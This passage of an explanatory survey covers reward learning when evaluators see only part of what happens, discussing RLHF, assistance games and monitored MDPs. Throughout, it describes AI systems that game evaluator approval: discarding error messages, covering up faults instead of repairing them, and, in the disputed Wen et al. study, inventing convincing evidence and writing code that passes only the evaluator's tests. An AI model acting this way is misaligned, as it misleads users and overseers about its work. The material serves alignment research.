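which is 0.3 here. An evaluator who is less than 30% trusting teaches the assistant to produce output the user doesn't want, at a cost of half a point. A more trusting evaluator teaches it to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it. By the formal definitions, skipping NumPy counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, since it removes the underestimation that a quiet success would have suffered. That is an odd label for an assistant that has justified nothing, and it suggests that the definition is somewhat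 wider than the idea behind it.

Default logging is best for the user, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust. It leaves a silent log only when the installation succeeds, while doing nothing always leaves one.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator and computed the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings tested. These runs check the algebra but are not evidence about how people judge or how language models respond.

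### An evaluator who knows the policy

In both examples the evaluator interprets a silent log the same way whatever the assistant does. The ideal evaluator mentioned earlier, who knows the policy and the environment exactly, would change her interpretation to fit the policy. Suppose CUDA installs half the time and she knows that the assistant always tries to install it and always discards its errors. A silent log then always means the installation failed, so her suspicion is 100% and the policy's apparent value is 3, the same as its actual value. If she knows instead that the assistant always stops after the drivers, she gives the silent log its actual value of 1. Leaving the messages on correctly ranks highest, with a score of 3.5. But she would need to reinterpret silence each time training changed the policy, and to know how often each installation succeeds.

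*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that a person needs only a well-calibrated idea of which policies the assistant might have in order to form well-calibrated beliefs about the world. Her beliefs are then right on average across all the assistants she might be facing, but training selects one assistant and favours the kind she overrates.

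Lang and colleagues demonstrate this with an evaluator who reasons perfectly and is unsure only of the policy. A run can start in either of two positions that look alike to her. From one of them, the assistant can take an extra step that reveals where it started. If that position was very bad, the learned policy can skip the step even when it is worth taking, because skipping it hides the bad start. If the position was very good, the learned policy can take the step even when it does harm, because taking it reveals the good start.

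The evaluator also can't solve the problem by answering more cleverly. In a concrete version of another of the paper's abstract examples, an assistant can repair a fault, cover it up or leave it showing. A successful repair and a cover-up look the same to the evaluator, and an attempted repair occasionally fails and leaves the fault showing. However she answers, the learned reward has to give a successful repair and a cover-up the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a visible fault, covering up earns the most reward on average, because it always hides the fault. If it is lower, leaving the fault alone earns the most. Attempting a repair is never the single best choice under either scoring. Solving the problem requires another change, such as showing her more or using a learning method that takes account of what she believes.

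### Do real people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on two tasks. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups could see the whole passage or program but didn't have time to check all of it.

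The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

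| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the reward model trained on similar arguments, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

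The evaluators were still trying after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before. But wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. On one problem, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. In question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. When training rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

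These results look like deceptive inflation in practice, but their cause is seriously disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages off after 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

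Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original setup, it had stayed at around 50%. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models trained with an ordinary RLHF pipeline.

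*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting off long inputs is common outside the best-funded laboratories. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check every answer against a long article.

The critics have the stronger argument about whether the training was standard practice. The original paper presented it as standard and didn't mention the missing passages, but no competent developer would choose to train a model on questions it cannot answer. Still, the amended experiment fits Lang and colleagues' account fairly well. A reward model without the passage can reward only how an argument sounds, and once both models had the passage, training improved the answers.

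A further run by Chandna and colleagues complicates this reading. They kept Llama 3.1 but restored the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so they report no reward hacking. Their criterion is stricter than that of Wen and colleagues, who required only that approval rise out of proportion to correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not run a new human study, so nobody can tell whether that model's arguments would have misled people more.

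The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The reward also covered only two easy tests by design, so it was a partial view whether or not the experiment's code had bugs. Both the original experiment and the rerun used models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are no guide to current systems.

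### When a helpful assistant hides things

The systems discussed so far gain from an evaluator's approval. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant without that motive would ever obscure what a person sees. They study *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it. In their version, the person and the assistant each see only part of the world.

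An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts, but not the reverse. Discarding error messages counts as interference because the installation would have run the same way if the assistant had kept them.

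Their version of the CUDA example reverses the earlier result. Logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. Afterwards the person can run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment would score −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and her average score rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. It is scored on what she does with the log, while RLHF would score it on her opinion of the log. More generally, if the assistant knows nothing that she can't observe, the two of them can always do as well as possible without any interference.

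This changes when the assistant has information of its own. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant can see which are compatible with her other software, but she can't, and the assistant can influence her only by removing versions from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones. She then picks from what is left and gets a version that works, even if she assumes the list is complete.

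If she doesn't know why entries are missing, removing them leaves her with less information. If she knows the assistant's rule, the short list gives her more information than the long one, because it shows her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference in this second sense, where the person takes the assistant's whole policy into account, is never necessary as long as both play optimally. The assistant also doesn't need to interfere in the first sense if it can send her messages freely, since it could tell her which versions will work. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, but for the CUDA list, a line saying "showing compatible versions only" would be quick to read and unlikely to be misunderstood.

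The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, she is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her preference about brand. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use that to schedule her later jobs.

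She could have communicated the same thing with an agreed code, such as picking the first machine if she prefers graphics processors, but hardly anyone would behave like that. If both sides can exchange messages freely, there is no reason for the trick. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one. That is true, but most people would be annoyed to discover the trick, and the example doesn't account for any effect on their trust.

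The remaining reason is human error, which applies even if neither side has private information. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values that setting at 4. She chooses according to the formula used for RLHF comparisons, with β at 1, so she makes more mistakes when the settings seem closer in value. With the summary, she picks correctly about 98% of the time and gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she is almost certain to be right when the difference is 7 but is right only 73% of the time when it is 1. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary.

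Emmons and colleagues show that for any value of β, there is a game in which interference is beneficial for this reason. In a simulated choice between products, they also found that the more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide some of the products, even though hiding them destroyed information that only the person could see. An evaluator therefore can't treat every hidden message as a sign of bad aims. She also can't tell from a shortened log alone whether the assistant cut it for her benefit or to raise its score.

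## Can actual value be recovered from feedback given on partial sight?

An evaluator's judgement can be sound even when she is wrong about what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball, and some of them approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the ball grasped, but it misled the training because the method treated it as approval of what the hand had actually done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If developers know that she thought the hand had closed on the ball, they can use her approval to train the hand to grasp.

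### One rating for two outcomes

Suppose an assistant that tidies a computer leaves the message "disk space freed" whether it empties a cache of temporary files or deletes old backups. The evaluator thinks the two equally likely, and her feedback puts the message 2 points above leaving the disk alone, which is worth 0. A learner that knows her belief can conclude that

½ × (value of emptying the cache) + ½ × (value of deleting the backups) = 2

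and nothing more. She may not mind which files went, in which case both outcomes are worth 2. Or emptying the cache may be worth 10 and deleting the backups −6. Both pairs average 2, so her feedback would be the same however often the developers asked her. Yet the pairs recommend opposite actions to an assistant that finds the cache empty and can only delete the backups or leave the disk alone. If the values are 2 and 2, it should delete the backups. If they are 10 and −6, it shouldn't.

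Standard RLHF credits the 2 points to whichever outcome occurred, which amounts to assuming that the values are 2 and 2.

Another message can break the tie. Suppose the assistant sometimes writes "4 GB freed", and the evaluator, who knows roughly how big the cache gets, is 90% sure that this means the assistant deleted the cache. If her feedback gives this message a value of 8.4, the two values must be 10 and −6, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 8.4. If they were 2 and 2, she would have given it a value of 2. The learner now has both values, although the evaluator has never seen which files the assistant deleted.

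### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Lang and colleagues work out in general how much such feedback can reveal. Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator chooses according to the usual formula, that the learner knows exactly what she believes after each observation, and that it has unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ then fits her feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

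Here G is her true return function, which gives a value to every possible course of events, and c is a constant.

The *belief matrix* B has a row for each observation and a column for each course of events. Each cell holds the probability she gives to that course of events after that observation. Multiplying B by G gives the apparent value of every observation. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, contains every adjustment to the returns that averages to zero when weighted by the probabilities in each row, and so leaves all the apparent values unchanged. When "disk space freed" is the only message, one such adjustment adds 8 to the cache's return and subtracts 8 from the backups' return.

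The rule Γ adds up the rewards of single states to give returns. Its *image*, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets, so G′ is an adjustment that her feedback cannot reveal and that rewards on states could produce.

The evaluator's choices reveal differences in apparent value, so they fix the apparent values up to a constant c. Adjusting the returns by any G′ in the kernel doesn't change those apparent values, so her choices cannot rule it out. The constant doesn't matter because it raises every option equally, but G′ can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the *ambiguity*. It contains only zero if the evaluator sees everything. When it contains more, no learning method can identify the true returns without a further assumption.

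Restricting to im Γ can remove an ambiguity that B alone would leave. In the NumPy example, only the silent log has more than one explanation. Trying NumPy before Python always fails, and comparing that run with one that does nothing shows that a failure lowers the value by 1 point. In another run, Python installs and then NumPy visibly fails. Adding the lost point back gives the value of installing Python and stopping, which is 0 in the earlier tables. If the evaluator is 90% trusting, the silent log is worth 4.5 on the same scale, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

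Actual value can't be recovered in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether the assistant left error messages on or discarded them, and no other log gives information about the value of either kind of success. The user values both at 10. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely when she sees that log, values of 9.4 with messages on and 10.6 with messages discarded would produce identical feedback. When CUDA installs half the time, this small shift makes discarding the messages look best, with an average of 3.3 against 3.2 for leaving them on, although leaving them on is actually half a point better. The feedback is also consistent with much larger shifts.

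### Training on what the evaluator believed

A belief-aware version of RLHF starts with a guess at the rewards, calculates the returns, and uses B to turn them into apparent values. It predicts the evaluator's choices from the apparent values and adjusts the rewards until the predictions match her actual choices. It then applies the learned rewards to what actually happens and looks for the policy with the highest return.

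Lang and colleagues tried this on both installers with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs and her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of courses of events. In the table, the points lost are the gap in actual value between the learned policy and the best one, with a penalty of 1 point for hiding errors or for verbose output.

| Example and chance of success | How the evaluator reads silence | Standard RLHF | Points lost | Belief-aware RLHF | Points lost |
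|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicious | Discards error messages | 0.5 | Discards error messages | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicious | Tries, with error messages on | 3.5 | Stops after the drivers | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% trusting | Skips NumPy | 2 | Uses default logging | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% trusting | Uses verbose logging | 0.5 | Uses default logging | 0 |

Accounting for beliefs restored the best policy in three of the four cases. In the first case, it still led to deceptive inflation because of the ambiguity between the two kinds of successful CUDA installation. The other CUDA case is ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The theory guarantees only the remaining two results, assuming the evaluator follows the formula perfectly and the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs.

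Modelling evaluators' beliefs can still leave several return functions that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of these lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would. They suggest research on methods that favour safe return functions or act cautiously while several still fit.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

No developer will know anyone's beliefs to the last decimal place. Theorem 5.4 deals with small errors, provided that the true belief matrix leaves no ambiguity. Suppose the learner uses a slightly wrong matrix and picks the returns that come closest to explaining the feedback. Then

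size of the error in the returns ≤ ρ × (size of the true returns) × Q

where ρ limits the error in the matrix and Q depends on the true matrix. Halving ρ halves the bound. But Q can be very large if the matrix is close to leaving an ambiguity.

In the disk example, the effect of a small error in the learner's assumption depends on how much the messages tell the evaluator. If she is 90% sure that "4 GB freed" means the cache and the learner assumes 88%, it infers values of 10.4 for deleting the cache and −6.4 for deleting the backups, close to the true 10 and −6. If she is only 55% sure, this message tells her little more than the other one did, and she rates it 2.8. A learner that assumes 53% makes the same two-point error as before, but infers 15.3 and −11.3. One that assumes 48% infers −18 and 22, so it concludes that deleting the backups is much better. The theorem does not cover an error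 that large.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole courses of events with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or a story is scary. Their *belief model* specifies the features an evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in every course of events, and how strongly she believes each to be present after every observation. It can also include known limits on her rewards. The return is the sum of the features' actual strengths, each multiplied by its reward. Her feedback is the same sum with believed strengths in place of actual ones. For simplicity, they mostly assume she can state this number directly.

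In one example, a child, Alice, cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives 1 to a story with a non-linear plot and a moral, each at strength 1, and 4 to a story with the same features at strengths 3 and 2. If n is the reward for non-linearity and m the reward for a moral, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n is 2 and m is −1. She gives 0 to a scary story with a moral, so scariness is worth 1, and −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral, so rule-breaking is worth −2. These four ratings are enough to predict what she would think of any other story, as long as the list of features is right.

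A belief model is *complete* if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the returns. This holds if the feature strengths of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of strengths that the evaluator believes she has seen, even if she is wrong about particular cases.

In another example, the evaluator rates blocks of code, and the features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid block contains a vulnerability that she misses. If she never believes that any block is vulnerable, her ratings carry no information about vulnerabilities, and a learner could learn to reward them. Adding one block whose vulnerability she notices removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one.

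Suppose validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −10. The evaluator gives −8 to the block whose fault she catches and 2 to the block whose fault she misses. A learner with information about what she noticed can attribute the 10-point difference to the vulnerability. If the learner instead assumes that both ratings reflect everything in the blocks, it has two different ratings for identical features. Its best estimate is then their average, −3, which makes a vulnerability look half as bad as it is. So the evaluator can miss some faults, but she has to catch each kind sometimes, and the learner needs to be able to tell when she did.

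### Can a foundation model supply the features?

In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute model that *covers* the true one. For any rewards the true model allows, the substitute must allow rewards that produce the same returns and feedback. If the substitute is also complete, developers can use it to infer the correct returns without knowing the true belief model. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and may have more.

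They illustrate this with a two-by-two grid containing a hand and a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't tell the top row from the bottom, and she doesn't care which is which. A model that treats mirror-image scenes as different can still cover her model. If it requires mirror-image scenes to have equal rewards, no ambiguity remains. Without that requirement, a bonus for pressing the button in one scene can cancel a penalty for pressing it in the mirror image, just as the cache could cancel the backups.

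For real systems, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. They cite research on sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to convert a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A similar map might convert the activity into the features an evaluator cares about. The theory requires such a map to exist, but nobody has to find it.

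The proposal uses two versions of the network. One stands in for the evaluator and receives only what she saw, while the other receives the full record. Developers train a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict her feedback from the first version. They then apply the same probe to the second version and use the probe's output as the return.

It is hard to make the first version share the evaluator's misunderstandings. If she merely lacks information, withholding the same information from the network may be enough. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what she saw. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They admit that a prompt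 may change the network's answers without changing its internal activity. Other researchers have found that this activity can still indicate whether a statement is true when the network's output is false.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments on it. Its requirements for the network are demanding. If the evaluator sees a 20% chance that a blank log hides a failure, the network's activity must represent a failure at one-fifth strength, or the probe will learn the wrong value for a real failure. Existing research on linear features makes this conceivable, but doesn't show that a network represents someone else's suspicions that way.

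### When the learner has to guess as well

These methods assume that the learner has the full record and only the evaluator lacks information, but often the learner has to infer the state too. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the learner first estimates how hidden states change and what observations they produce. It updates its probabilities for the current state after each observation, then learns rewards from comparisons between the courses of events it has inferred. The analysis doesn't model what the evaluator believes.

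An error in the learned model enters at every update, so errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay under control if there are finitely many states and observations, the learner knows how the initial states are distributed, its model has the right mathematical form, and its estimates are already close to the truth. They also require that

α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1

κ₁ is the smallest overlap between the possible futures of any two states after the same action, and κ₂ is the smallest overlap between the observations they produce. Both range from 0 to 1. The average error in the learner's beliefs after t steps is then at most

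c(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c grows with the error in the learned model. With α at 0.5 the belief error never exceeds 2c, and with α at 0.9 it never exceeds 10c.

The condition on α is strict. If κ₂ is 0.5, any two states must share more than 60% of their possible next states, weighted by probability. A broken installation that stays broken until someone repairs it shares no next states with a working one that keeps working. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover lasting hidden damage, which is much of what an evaluator would want to know about. The condition is a sufficient one, so the method may still work when it isn't met, but the theorem gives no way to tell when.

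Zolnouri and Cayci divide the error in the learned rewards into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more. The second comes from a wrong model of the hidden states, which more comparisons don't fix. The third comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable.

### Evaluators who don't look closely

An evaluator may also have the evidence in front of her and skim it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes her choice between two options as

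log(P / (1 − P)) = η + βΔ

P is the probability that she picks option 1, and Δ is how much better she would judge it after careful thought. The usual formula uses a single β for every comparison, but here β measures how much attention she gives this particular difference. The default η covers influences such as a familiar format or the order of the options.

Suppose η is 0 and she picks option 1 about 55% of the time. Option 1 may be better by only 0.2, with β at 1, or it may be better by 4, with β at 0.05 because she almost entirely overlooked the difference. Xing calls the comparison "hard because close" in the first case and "hard because hidden" in the second. A standard reward model treats both as near-ties, so it will score a serious but subtle fault as a trivial one.

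Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most choices are correct. Xing gives an example with three items, and the following numbers reproduce the effect. Answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. β is 0.5 for B and C, whose difference is easy to see, but only 0.1 for A and B and 0.05 for A and C. A then beats each of B and C 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62.2% of the time, so the better answer wins most comparisons in every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins 54.9% of its comparisons overall and A only 52.5%, so a standard reward model ranks B above A.

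Xing proves that one score per answer can account for such choices exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. Here, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no such scores fit exactly. If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the sum is always zero and the scores are in the right order.

Xing found cycles in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so would differences in taste among voters, so we can't tell the cause from the votes alone. The formula is also partly an assumption. Its form comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it, but Xing derives it exactly only for a special case.

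More data can help, but the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows in proportion to 1 / (βΔ)², so an evaluator who gives a tenth of the attention must make about a hundred times as many. If the learner knows neither her attention nor her defaults, it cannot separate them from what she values, however many comparisons she makes.

### Who knows what the evaluator believed?

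One objection is that the evaluator's belief model is also unobserved. The blank log's apparent value of −1 could mean that she sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure worth −5, or a 10% chance of one worth −10. Her feedback on visible failures helps by showing that a failure alone is worth −5. But it can't show how much she minds concealment, because visible failures don't involve any. Her choices alone therefore don't reveal whether she is very suspicious or strongly dislikes having failures hidden from her.

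There is also no single belief model to find. Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs differ from person to person, and that modeling even a perfectly rational evaluator requires specifying which policies she thinks the assistant might have. Those expectations will change as she gets to know the assistant.

Lang and Forré accept part of the objection. A belief model always exists in a trivial form, with a single feature called "goodness", but anyone who knew this model would already know the returns. The approach is therefore useful only where an evaluator's beliefs are easier to establish than her values. This is plausible for familiar tools, because developers can ask a user what she thinks a blank log means, and she can say "I assumed it hadn't tried" much more easily than she can give a value for every possible outcome. Developers can also record more than her choices, such as how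 long she takes to make them. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that single choices did not.

Asking her won't help with a consequence she has never imagined. If it doesn't occur to her that tidying a disk could mean deleting backups, she reads "disk space freed" as good news about the cache, and the backups get a probability of zero in every row of the belief matrix. Her feedback then contains no information about their value, however many ratings she gives and however well the developers model her beliefs. Someone has to open the disk and show her that the backups are gone, and a single inspection could reveal the −6. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few such complete observations, which take more effort, with many easier, partial ones.

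## How can a system learn when the reward for many of its actions is never shown to it?

Lang and colleagues propose mixing a few complete observations with many partial ones. In a simpler, related setup, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the system sees either the true reward or nothing. It sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at a task), but it is evaluated on all of them. The rewards it sees are chosen at random in one version, while in the active version the system requests the ones it would learn most from and tries to make few requests.

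A model trained on the visible rewards can estimate what the episodes with hidden rewards were worth. Those episodes are useful because they still show how the world responds to the system's actions. The baseline is to discard them, which makes learning slow. If 10% of 1,000 episodes have a visible reward, the system learns from only 100 and ignores the other 900.

The system can also look for easily observed signs that predict the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose real reward is a person's detailed inspection of an office. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of the inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and predicts it nearly as well. According to the paper, such a robot would have a reason to be open about its work. It would avoid hiding a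 mess under the rug, because that would please the user but her reaction would no longer predict the real reward. This seems right as long as the inspection sometimes includes looking under the rug.

### An environment and a monitor

Whether a reward is visible can depend on more than chance and requests. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes a household robot that waters plants. The robot learns from its owner's approval or from soil sensors, but the owner is sometimes away and sensors for every plant would be expensive. The plants need the same care when the owner is away, so watering them has the same value whether or not the robot sees a reward.

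*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases. A Markov decision process is the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the *monitor*, with its own states, actions and rewards. For the robot, the monitor's state could be whether the owner is home, its action asking her to look, and its reward −0.2 for interrupting her.

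After each step the environment produces a reward rᴱ. The monitor either passes it on unchanged or returns ⊥, which means "unobserved". The system's aim is to maximize

(r₁ᴱ + r₁ᴹ) + γ(r₂ᴱ + r₂ᴹ) + γ²(r₃ᴱ + r₃ᴹ) + …

where rᴹ is the monitor's reward and γ shrinks the weight of later steps, as before. Hidden rewards count in full.

In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's first experiment, watering a dry plant earns a reward of 1, and asking to be monitored subtracts 0.2. The table shows how two simple ways of handling ⊥ would treat a single step beside a dry plant.

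| Action | Actual value | Estimate if missing rewards count as 0 | Estimate if the learner ignores steps with missing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water without asking | 1 | 0 | Stays at the starting guess |
| Water and ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait without asking | 0 | 0 | Stays at the starting guess |
| Wait and ask | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Counting missing rewards as 0 teaches the robot to ask every time it waters, which lowers its reward by 0.2 each time. If the owner is on holiday and nobody can answer, watering and waiting both score 0, so the robot has no reason to water. If the robot ignores missing rewards instead, the result depends on its starting guess. With a guess of 0 it again asks every time, and with a guess of 2 it never asks and can't tell whether watering is better than waiting.

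A better method is to learn a separate *reward model* from the monitored steps and use its predictions for the unmonitored ones. Once the model has learned that watering a dry plant is worth 1, watering without asking scores 1 and becomes the best choice. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained neural networks in all three ways on a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants, which has more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot with a reward model soon stopped asking and learned to water well. The one that ignored missing rewards kept asking whenever it watered, as expected from the table for a starting guess of 0. The one that counted them as 0 asked all the time, even when it had nothing to water, which can't be explained from the table.

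### Why optimism fails

A reward model needs some visible rewards to learn from, so the system has to find them. A common way to explore is to be optimistic: the system starts with a high estimate for every action and takes whichever looks best. Each attempt either confirms the estimate or lowers it, and the system switches when another action looks better.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this goes wrong. A system starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin to its left and a large one at the far right. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step away, the large coin is worth 1 and is four steps away, and each step after the first multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the system first guesses that both coins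 are worth 1, then after discounting, the small coin looks worth 1 and the large one 0.9³, or about 0.73.

It therefore takes the small coin. If it saw the reward, it would lower its estimate to 0.1 and go right the next time. Because the reward is hidden, the estimate stays at 1 and the system goes left on every attempt, earning 0.1 instead of 0.73. It also never presses the button, because the penalty for pressing it makes any plan that includes the button look worse than the same plan without it. The system would have to press the button to discover the best policy, even though that policy doesn't use it.

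Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploring from earning. Their method counts how often the system has taken each action in each combined state of environment and monitor, and makes the least-tried combination its target. If N is the target's count at step t, the system heads for the target when

log t / N > threshold

and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, every combination needs 7 visits by step 1,000 but only 14 by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time.

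To reach its target, the system learns, for each combination, a separate function that predicts how often and how soon it will get there. The training signal is 1 when the system reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The system can always see this signal, so missing rewards can't mislead its exploration. Pressing the button is one more combination with a low count, so the system tries it.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method leads to the best policy if the system can get from any state to any other and can see every reward under some condition of the monitor. They tested it in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, including one that hides half of the non-zero rewards at random and one that reveals rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. They ran each setup 100 times, and it was the only one of six exploration methods that found the best policy in the vast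 majority of runs in every setup. Optimism, one of the other methods, failed even with the random monitor.

The first condition of the proof is a serious restriction outside a grid world. It requires that a robot can get from any state to any other, which means it can undo anything it does. In a real house, a method that tries every action in every state would eventually make the robot do something it can't undo, such as pouring water into the television.

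### Rewards that can never be seen

The second condition often fails too. For example, the owner may never be home in the evening, so the robot never learns what its evening work is worth. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem *unsolvable* if even one reward is never observable, since no amount of exploring can then guarantee finding the best policy.

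They aim instead for a *minimax* policy, the one that does best in the worst case across every set of rewards that fits what the system could ever observe. In practice, the system gives each reward it can never see the lowest possible value. In their example, going right leads to a snake (−10), going up leads to gold bars (0.1), and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest (1), but the system never sees which. The minimax policy takes the gold. It would do so even if the system had good reason to be 95% sure of the chest, which would make going left worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. Less cautious rules would take those odds into account.

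Pessimism creates a difficulty of its own, because a system that assumes the worst about unseen rewards won't go and look at them. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the system assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it earns a bonus for trying to see one. The bonus depends on an upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal the reward. After n failures this is

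1 − exp(−b / n)

where b sets how confident the system must be before it gives up. With b at 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The system keeps looking for a reward that is merely hard to see, but gradually stops looking for one that nobody will ever show it.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how long learning takes. With high probability, the system's policy is within ε of the minimax value on all but roughly

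|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all. If the monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times higher than if it always does. They show in a simpler setting that no method could do much better in this respect.

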